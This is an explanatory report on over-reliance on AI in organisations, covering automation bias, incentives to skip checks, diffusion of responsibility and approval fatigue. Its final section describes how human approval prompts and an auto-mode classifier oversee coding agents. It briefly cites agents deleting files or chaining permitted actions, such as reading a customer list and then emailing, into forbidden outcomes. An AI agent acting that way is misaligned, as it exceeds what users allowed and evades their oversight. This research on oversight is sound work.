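# Over-reliance on AI at work and the shifting of responsibility in organisations

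## What over-reliance and shifted responsibility mean

Over-reliance on AI means accepting wrong AI output when a check the person could have made would have caught the error. In organisations, several people handle the same output, so responsibility for it can fall on none of them or on the wrong one. In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's annual report and forwards the summary to her manager. The summary gives the whole group's revenue as the revenue of one division. The manager approves it, and the wrong figure goes into a purchasing decision. The analyst assumed that her manager would check the numbers, while the manager assumed that she had already compared them with the annual report, which would have taken her two minutes.

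### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Here, "checking" means any effort to find out whether an output is right before using it, approving it or passing it on. Whether or not anyone checks, there are four possible results, because the output can be right or wrong and the person can accept or reject it.

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| The AI output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
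| The AI output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, calls this way of sorting decisions the traditional view. It defines over-reliance as accepting any wrong advice. The definition used here is narrower because it leaves out errors that the person could not have found. If the annual report itself had contained a misprint, the analyst would have passed on a wrong figure, but that would not have been over-reliance.

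Over-reliance is hard to see from outside, as an invented example shows. Suppose the analyst handles 100 summaries in a quarter, and 10 of them contain an error she could have found. She accepts 7 of those 10, catches the other 3, and accepts all 90 correct summaries. Her over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs she accepted, which is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Her manager sees a much more reassuring result, because she dealt correctly with 93 of the 100 summaries. A colleague who forwarded everything unread would have scored 90. A large failure of checking therefore lowers overall accuracy by only a few points as long as the assistant is usually right. The 70% is visible only to someone who already knows which summaries were wrong. Experimenters know because they can plant the errors, but offices usually don't have that information.

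Accuracy is still the most common measure in the literature. Raees and Papangelis count 16 studies that report it and 13 that report over-reliance separately. Eight report how often people agree with the AI. That rate would be 97% in the example, but it doesn't measure whether people were right to agree.

The four cells also can't distinguish agreeing with an AI from relying on it. Suppose the analyst had written down her own answer first, and on 4 of the 7 bad summaries had made the same mistake by herself. The assistant would then have misled her only on the other 3, where she gave up a right answer. An alternative scheme, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, counts only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ. It measures how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice, and how often they drop a wrong answer for right advice. This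 is a better measure of influence, but it requires a first answer, and people who use an assistant to save time seldom write one. Nearly all the experiments (20 of 22) also used laypeople or crowd workers, so they don't closely resemble an analyst doing her own job.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. A person can distrust a tool and still use its answer because the deadline is in an hour. For this reason, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, and adds that it is typically unintentional.

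### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists were studying these problems in control rooms and cockpits long before AI assistants existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial processes in which automatic control does the routine work and the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become.

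Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation badly. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. This insufficient monitoring of an automated system is called complacency. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. The other tasks were therefore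 taking their attention, which explains the missed failures better than boredom or laziness does.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA, Skitka distinguishes the two resulting errors. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it.

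Her first experiment measured both. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also issued six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average.

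The students underrated the aid and still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, which suggests that excessive faith in the machine was not the reason they followed it. The group with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. As with the 100 summaries, overall results improved, but a new kind of error appeared.

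The second experiment is relevant to the analyst and her manager because it added another person. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Telling people that they must verify every directive had no significant effect either, nor did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. The only measure that helped was teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand. Those students made 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. The co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve and so was distracted while monitoring, but most managers are distracted too.

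In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. They found both in experts as well as novices, and held that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka's result suggests that training can reduce some of the errors.

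Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of these errors and so lead to ineffective remedies, such as more training for someone whose errors had another cause. The objection seems right as a warning about causes. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) partly anticipated it. They used "misuse" for over-reliance by operators and "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how people will then perform it, and they noted that abuse can promote misuse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise look at the technical design and the organisation as well as the user. This report uses "over-reliance" to describe what happened to the output, without implying whose fault it was.

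### From alarms to fluent text

An alarm or a credit score conveys a single claim, which a person can check against a gauge or a file. The analyst's summary may contain forty claims, one of which is wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways in which large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, complicate the question of reliance. A person can accept the general direction of a text but doubt one sentence, or accept a sentence without noticing the number in it, so there is often no single moment of acceptance. People also use these models over many turns, and an early suggestion can shape how they frame everything afterwards. A model can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and current models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are. In the cockpit example, a gauge on the same screen contradicted the aid, but in the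 summary the wrong revenue figure looks exactly like the right ones.

Omission errors also change. If the summary leaves out a lawsuit pending against the supplier, the analyst sees nothing to reject. She would have to discover the gap by reading the annual report, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

It is uncertain how far the cockpit findings apply to text. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge a general lack of empirical evidence on over-reliance on language models, and in most of the few experiments they cite, people judge whether a factual statement is true. They attribute the gap partly, and plausibly, to missing methods of measurement. Without that evidence, Skitka's error rates can't serve as estimates for office work, though the same two kinds of error probably occur there.

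### Feeling responsible and having to answer

"Who was responsible for the wrong figure?" can mean at least three things. Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as theirs to get right. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to others and bear the consequences. Legal liability is what a court can enforce, such as an obligation to pay for damage. In the opening case, the three may not fall on the same party. The manager has to explain the purchase to the board, the company pays if a contract goes wrong, and quite possibly nobody ever felt that the figure was theirs to get right.

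Debates about algorithms often confuse responsibility with accountability. Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, criticise research on shifting responsibility in organisations for not clearly distinguishing the two. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, similarly objects that the discussion concentrates on how opaque the algorithms are, even though accountability is a social practice. An organisation could have a fully transparent tool and still have nobody whose job is to answer for its output.

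Felt responsibility matters most for checking, because it operates before anything has gone wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* takes a similar idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished a "sense of responsibility" (reflecting beforehand on what one's actions may do to others) from legal and moral responsibility. The article describes research on self-driving vehicles in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take back control. Respondents overall said they accepted responsibility when operating such a vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if a problem arose. Behaviour on the road might differ from these intentions, but the finding suggests that saying "I am responsible" is a weak guide to readiness to act.

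Research on pilots shows a similar gap between imposed and felt duties. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability did perform better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers students as well as commercial pilots, reports that participants with this sense of accountability checked the automation more and made fewer errors. "Internalised accountability" is close to what felt responsibility means here. The comparison relies on self-reports, so it may simply reflect that careful people both check more and feel more accountable. Still, it gives reason to doubt that naming an accountable person in a policy will by itself make that person check.

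### Up, out and down

Responsibility can shift in three directions. It shifts upward when it moves to a manager, a further reviewer, a risk team or another higher authority. The analyst shifted responsibility upward when she left the numbers to her manager, without anyone having to say anything.

An outward shift moves responsibility to the tool, its supplier, a contractor or an outside body. tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a hiring manager who knows that a screening tool has bias problems, uses it anyway, and then blames "the system" for a discriminatory outcome. The post rightly distinguishes this from automation bias. The manager knows the tool's flaws and uses it as cover, so a clearer warning on the screen would not help. Outward shifts can also be innocent, as when a person believes that the supplier has tested for the error.

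A downward shift places blame on the worker nearest the error, who had little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. In 2018 a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* lists those who might be responsible: the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators who had allowed the testing. Blaming only the driver, without examining the others' decisions about the vehicle and the test, would be a downward shift.

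People can shift responsibility upward or outward before any error exists, by assuming that somebody else is dealing with the matter. Downward shifts mostly come after an error, when an organisation needs someone to blame. One wrong figure can lead to all three shifts. Experiments on whom observers blame cover only part of this, because they begin after the harm is done.

Over-reliance and shifted responsibility can each occur alone, but they are worth studying together because each may feed the other. Less checking makes responsibility easier to disown. An analyst who never opened the annual report cannot defend the figure, and can truthfully say it came from the assistant. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, makes the philosophical version of this argument, that organisations increasingly separate action from comprehension. Disowning responsibility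 also weakens the reason to check, because two minutes with the annual report seem wasted to someone who thinks the numbers are her manager's responsibility.

Skitka's first experiment offers a little evidence of a connection between over-reliance and shifted responsibility. After the flights, she asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The more strongly they agreed, the more errors they had made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The analysis included only 39 students. Because they answered after the flights, some may have stopped looking at the gauges because they had handed over responsibility, while others may have stopped for some other reason and decided only later that the aid had been in charge.

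## Why people check less when AI is usually right

Most checks on a good assistant find nothing, and people who notice this begin to skip them. Skipping a check can be a sound decision for the worker and a bad one for her employer. A simple model shows how. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that the checker herself bears if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. She gains from checking when

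p × d × L > c

### What a check is worth, and to whom

The analyst in the earlier example, who uses an AI assistant to summarise annual reports, could have looked up the one wrong revenue figure in two minutes, but she didn't know beforehand which figure was wrong. She would have had to compare the whole summary with the report, which might take twenty minutes and cost £15 of her time. If such a check finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs her £500 in lost bonus and extra work, then checking is worth 0.10 × 0.8 × £500 = £40 to her when one summary in ten is wrong. That is more than the £15 cost, so she checks. If a new version of the assistant gets only one summary in fifty wrong, the same check is worth £8, which is less than it costs, so she skips it.

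Skipping the check makes sense for her, but the £500 counts only her own loss. If a wrong figure costs the organisation £5,000, the check she skipped was worth £80 to it, more than five times what the check would have cost. She stops checking once the assistant's error rate falls below 3.75%, but her employer would want her to continue until it fell below 0.375%.

Sharing the blame weakens the incentive to check, just as improving the tool does. At an error rate of 5%, a check is worth £20 to the analyst, so she makes it. If she expects her manager to take half the blame, her loss from a missed error falls to £250 and the check is worth only £10, which is too little to justify making it. If the manager reasons the same way about his half, neither of them checks, although either would have done so if they had carried all the blame.

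The model also implies that more errors can go uncorrected when the assistant is more accurate. The table shows what happens to 100 summaries as the error rate falls, assuming that the analyst corrects every error she finds at no extra cost and that each check costs the organisation the same £15 of her time.

| Summaries with an error | Does she check? | Errors that get through | Total cost to her | Total cost to the organisation |
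|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2 | £2,500 | £11,500 |
| 4% | Yes | 0.8 | £1,900 | £5,500 |
| 3% | No | 3 | £1,500 | £15,000 |
| 2% | No | 2 | £1,000 | £10,000 |

When the assistant's error rate falls from 4% to 3%, the number of errors that get through almost quadruples. The analyst is better off with each improvement, so she has no reason to complain about the new version, but her employer is worse off until the assistant improves much more. At an error rate of 2%, the organisation has as many wrong figures in its purchasing decisions as at 10%, although it has saved the cost of checking.

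### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

Near the break-even point, small differences in how well people check greatly change how many errors get through. If 5% of summaries contain an error, a missed error costs £500 and a check costs £15, checking breaks even when it finds 60% of errors. A colleague who would find 62% of errors checks every summary and lets 38% of the errors through, while one who would find 58% checks none and lets them all through.

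Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version of this calculation. Their worker chooses how often to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to spend checking what comes back. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Her net gain from checking is

(1 − p_a) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a is the AI's chance of getting the task right and p_w is the worker's own. She gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure. Doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by C_w. Checking with effort s lowers it by C_v(s) and finds an error with probability φ(s). The expression is a longer form of p × d × L − c that treats L more carefully, because catching an error is worth less to someone who must then redo the work and might get it wrong herself.

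Depending on her abilities, the worker does best by working manually, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. Huang and colleagues show why she can switch suddenly between these approaches. For any fixed amount of checking, her total benefit is a straight-line function of the share of tasks she delegates, so it is highest when she delegates everything or nothing. A tiny change in ability can turn the line's slope from negative to positive, and her best choice then jumps from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

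With their illustrative values, a worker who is better at checking the AI can produce worse work, because being able to check makes delegating more attractive. The AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and doing a task by hand takes 1.3 off her payoff. If her checking ability is 0.22 on their scale, then under their formulas she does every task by hand and gets 75% right. At 0.24 she delegates every task, catches about a fifth of the AI's errors and gets about 70% right. She gains almost nothing from the switch, and the value of her work to her employer falls from about 7.1 to 6.1.

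With the same values, the best amount of checking on delegated work shrinks gradually towards zero as ability falls, because the worker can always check a little less. In the simpler model, each check takes a fixed amount of effort, so checking stops all at once. Real work probably falls between the two, since opening the annual report takes some effort, but the worker can then read as much or as little of it as she likes.

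This is a theoretical account of a worker who calculates correctly, so it shows that checking can collapse without any bias. Training people out of their biases would therefore not necessarily restore checking. Huang and colleagues report that the main patterns hold when tasks vary in difficulty and when workers misjudge the AI.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea that better AI reduces human effort. In his model, a recruiter sees the AI's signal about a candidate and can either follow it or spend effort finding out the truth. She investigates only when the signal leaves her in real doubt. A more precise AI leaves her in doubt less often, so she investigates fewer candidates. Her decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because she always investigates, and also when it never errs. Between these extremes,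 they can get worse as the AI gets better.

He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included maths scores, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions. One was almost always right, the "good" AI was right about 85% of the time, and the "bad" AI about 75%. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their version was, and they practised with feedback on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

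Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, around 20 seconds. Those with the bad AI spent roughly 10 seconds longer. Recruiters followed the good AI's recommendations about 74% of the time and the bad AI's about 53%. But the number of sections they clicked open did not differ significantly, so the evidence of extra effort is mainly the extra time.

The experiment supports the claim that people work less hard with a better tool, but the evidence that they also make worse decisions is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The good AI raised this by about 2 percentage points and the bad AI by about 3, a difference well within chance (p = 0.52). The bad AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but that difference was borderline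 (p = 0.05 and 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and leaves out the comparison that showed no significant difference.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out another problem with the comparison, which is that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that its tool had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the other read "well" and "some". Recruiters may have responded to this wording, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell. If they did, an employer might keep people alert by describing a good tool more modestly instead of giving them a worse one.

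### When people misjudge the odds

So far the worker has known p, d and L, but real workers have to guess them, and a wrong guess causes a different kind of neglect. Suppose one summary in ten is wrong, but the analyst believes it is one in fifty. She skips a check that was worth £40 by her own standards. Raising her stake in the outcome is a remedy for rational neglect, but it does much less for someone who believes there are hardly any errors to find.

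A survey of office workers is consistent with both kinds. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. In the model, confidence in the AI means a low estimate of p, and confidence in oneself probably means a high estimate of d. The survey cannot show whether these estimates were right, because it relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking. An easy task could also explain both the confidence and the lack of thought.

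Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven reasoning puzzles of a well-known type, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

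In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong.

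The 79.8% includes people who would have given the wrong answer without the chatbot, because its answer was the one the puzzles tempt people to give. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% for people working alone to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm, and it is still large. The word "surrender" is also stronger than the data support. Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers and infer from a wrong answer that no scrutiny took place, so somebody who thought hard and found the chatbot's explanation convincing would also count as having surrendered.

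That first experiment didn't reward accuracy, so people had little to lose by copying the chatbot. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They still got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, while people offered the same rewards got 64.2% right without the chatbot. Because the rewards and feedback came together, it is unclear whether people checked more because they had a reason to or because they learned that the chatbot made mistakes.

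*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Few of these details appear in online text, so the language model was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

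The second experiment, with 812 people, compared groups with and without stakes. With stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing, so people could expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Among people with stakes, those with AI advice reported average confidence of 73.5 and were correct 17% of the time, while those without AI reported 37.7 and were correct 33% of the time. The stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions and raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%.

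Even so, most of the damage remained, which suggests that misjudgement was the main cause. Participants thought they knew the answer and were not saving effort on something they didn't care about. A third experiment reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. A fourth displayed the advice automatically, as many search engines and writing tools now do, and the result was nearly the same.

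The questions in these studies are far from ordinary use, where the AI's advice is usually right and worth taking. Participants probably brought that experience with them and mistakenly applied a general impression of the AI to a subject on which it was almost always wrong. The analyst can make the same mistake if her assistant summarises prose very well but confuses a group's revenue with a division's. The relevant p is the error rate for this kind of claim, which she seldom knows.

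Fluent writing may help to hide the difference. Shaw and Nave argue that people scrutinise a fluent, confident answer less because it does not produce the sense of conflict that makes them stop and think. This is plausible, but their experiments did not compare a fluent chatbot with a clumsy one. The rise in confidence is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it.

Time pressure affects the other side of the calculation, because it makes each minute of checking harder to spare. A person with a deadline may skip checks even when she is fully aware of the risk. In the second of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They opened the chatbot slightly less often than participants without a limit and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3%, against 74.6%), but their own thinking got worse. Among regular users of the chatbot,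 accuracy on the puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Across the three studies, people who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one if they were under time pressure. In the model, time pressure raised c and lowered d.

### When less checking gives better results

The strongest counterargument is that people are often worse than the AI they are supposed to check. Collins uses the recruiter experiment to argue this. The good AI was right about 85% of the time by itself, while recruiters who used it were right 74.4% of the time. Their interventions lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so an employer who cared only about the result would have done better to accept every recommendation. Even the recruiters whose tool was almost always right, and who had been told so, departed from its advice about 15% of the time, which on this reading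 means they relied on it too little.

The simple model leaves this out because in it a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the checker also replaces 5% of the correct outputs with wrong ones, then at an error rate of 2% she finds 1.6 errors in every 100 outputs and creates 4.9 new ones. The check that was worth £80 to the organisation now costs it £165 on average, not counting her pay. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

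Whether the objection applies depends on the evidence the checker has. The analyst can look up the revenue in the annual report, so she will hardly ever reject a correct figure. The recruiters had only some facts from a CV and their own impression of what these implied about a person's maths. They were giving a second opinion, and a second opinion from a weaker judge tends to lower accuracy. Much office work involves both kinds of checking. For example, a summary may contain both figures and a view of whether the supplier is financially healthy.

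*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but adding AI raised it when the people were better. Losses appeared in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks where they created content.

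This supports the objection, though not for every kind of work. The benchmark is demanding, since a combination of person and AI has to beat whichever of the two is stronger alone. The combinations did better on average than people alone. The experiments were published between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so most of them predate the assistants now in offices. AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, so human second-guessing presumably does harm in a wider range of decisions. But content creation has also become a much larger part of what people use AI for, and the experiments found the opposite there.

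Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. Their accurate chatbot raised scores by 25 points. But an employer can make that choice sensibly only if somebody knows how accurate the system is on the work in question. The recruiters' tool came with a measured accuracy of 85%, but most assistants come with no such figure for the task at hand, so an office has to find it by checking outputs. If everybody stops checking because the tool seems good, nobody will notice when it gets worse or when the work changes.

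### Measuring reliance in longer work

The experiments above count how often people accepted or rejected the AI's answers. Other measures track how people change their own answers. "Switch fraction" is the share of cases in which a person changes her answer after seeing the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far she moves her numerical estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If she first estimates 100, the AI says 200 and she settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. None of these measures suits long exchanges, such as a programmer working back and forth with an assistant for an afternoon.

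*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of their work a person handed over to AI. Software records the person's screen, keystrokes and clicks, and turns the recording into a list of steps. For every step that involved AI, a language model estimates the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the work took n steps and would have taken m without AI, the score is (m − n) / m. A programmer who finished a task in 6 steps that would have taken 10 without AI has a score of 0.4.

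To test their score, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of AI-written code that the developers kept was 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.072), and the developers' own ratings of mental load were almost identical. Padmakumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the older measures miss what theirs detects. That seems fair for the ratings, but the share of code was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group, and a larger study might well have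 found that difference significant.

The score depends on an estimate of the steps a person would have taken without AI. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these steps at least moderately plausible, but the estimates describe an average person, so an expert who would have needed few steps can appear to have saved many. The score also doesn't measure whether the AI's output was wrong, so a high score doesn't by itself show over-reliance. To get closer to measuring over-reliance, Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. Those who had offloaded more generally understood their code less. A small group with moderate to high offloading scores still understood their code well. These developers had been using the AI to learn about kinds of programming they didn't know.

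## When approval and review become routine

An AI agent carries out a series of actions with software tools, and it may delete a database before anyone checks its work. That is harder to undo than forwarding a wrong figure, which an analyst can correct the next day. Companies that build agents therefore make them ask a person's permission before certain actions. These requests are called approval prompts, and a programmer who works with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of them a day.

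### One approval, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. A minute later the agent proposes a command to install a missing software package and stops to wait for approval. A box shows the command and lets the developer allow it, allow it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse it. The developer, who has started on an email in the meantime, switches back, recognises the general form of the command and clicks "allow". The agent then resumes work until the next prompt.

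An approval prompt is meant to make a worker read the command an AI agent wants to run, but she can answer it without reading. Allowing the command takes a second and ends the interruption, whereas refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. Reading also takes the same effort every time and almost never prevents a loss, so a worker who weighs that effort against the benefit will soon stop reading.

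Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

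Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't guarantee an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents, and in 80 the user had switched to approving everything automatically. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send email, but cause harm by doing one after the other. Someone who sees only the request to send an email is unlikely to notice.

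### Why people miss rare dangers

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. After a developer has seen forty harmless approval prompts from an AI agent, the forty-first looks familiar before they have read it. People who work with agents usually call the result "approval fatigue", though "fatigue" may mislead, since a well-rested person can habituate too.

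Even if she read every prompt, she could still miss problems that are rare. In visual search studies, people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a threat in an X-ray of a bag. When targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from about 10% to 30–40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average.

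A calculation shows how much damage such a shift can do. Imagine that each command arouses some amount of suspicion in the developer, and that she refuses it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies around one average for safe commands and a higher average for dangerous ones, with the same normal spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, k the number of safe commands for each dangerous one, and r the cost of missing a danger divided by the cost of refusing a safe command. Measured upwards from the average for safe commands, the threshold that minimises her total cost is

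d/2 + ln(k/r)/d

Suppose d = 2.2, half the commands are dangerous, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The reviewer's best threshold is then 1.1, at which she catches 86% of dangerous commands and needlessly refuses 14% of safe ones. If only one command in 50 is dangerous, her best threshold rises to about 2.9 and she catches only 25% of dangerous commands, even though her ability to tell them from safe ones hasn't changed. In a session of 50 prompts, she now makes fewer than one mistake on average, whereas the old threshold would have produced about seven, nearly all of them needless refusals.

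The shift is therefore sensible if the two mistakes are equally bad, but a deleted database is almost always worse than a ten-second delay. If missing a danger is 49 times as bad as refusing a safe command, the best threshold in the example falls back to 1.1. The developer would then have to put up with six or seven needless refusals per session. She would notice each one immediately, while the disaster they guard against may never happen.

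Feedback can make the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger effect in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An approval prompt arguably gives a crude form of this feedback, because the developer clicks "allow" and nothing bad happens. Caruso and colleagues' pooled estimate may be somewhat inflated, as smaller studies reported larger effects. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same problem in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

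The threshold may not explain all the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Telling people that dangers are more common than they think will not help much if their minds are wandering. All of this research used images, and a shell command is harder to take in at a glance than an image of a suitcase.

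### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has measured how people respond to approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

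The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

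Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, or about 5% (right-hand column). Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

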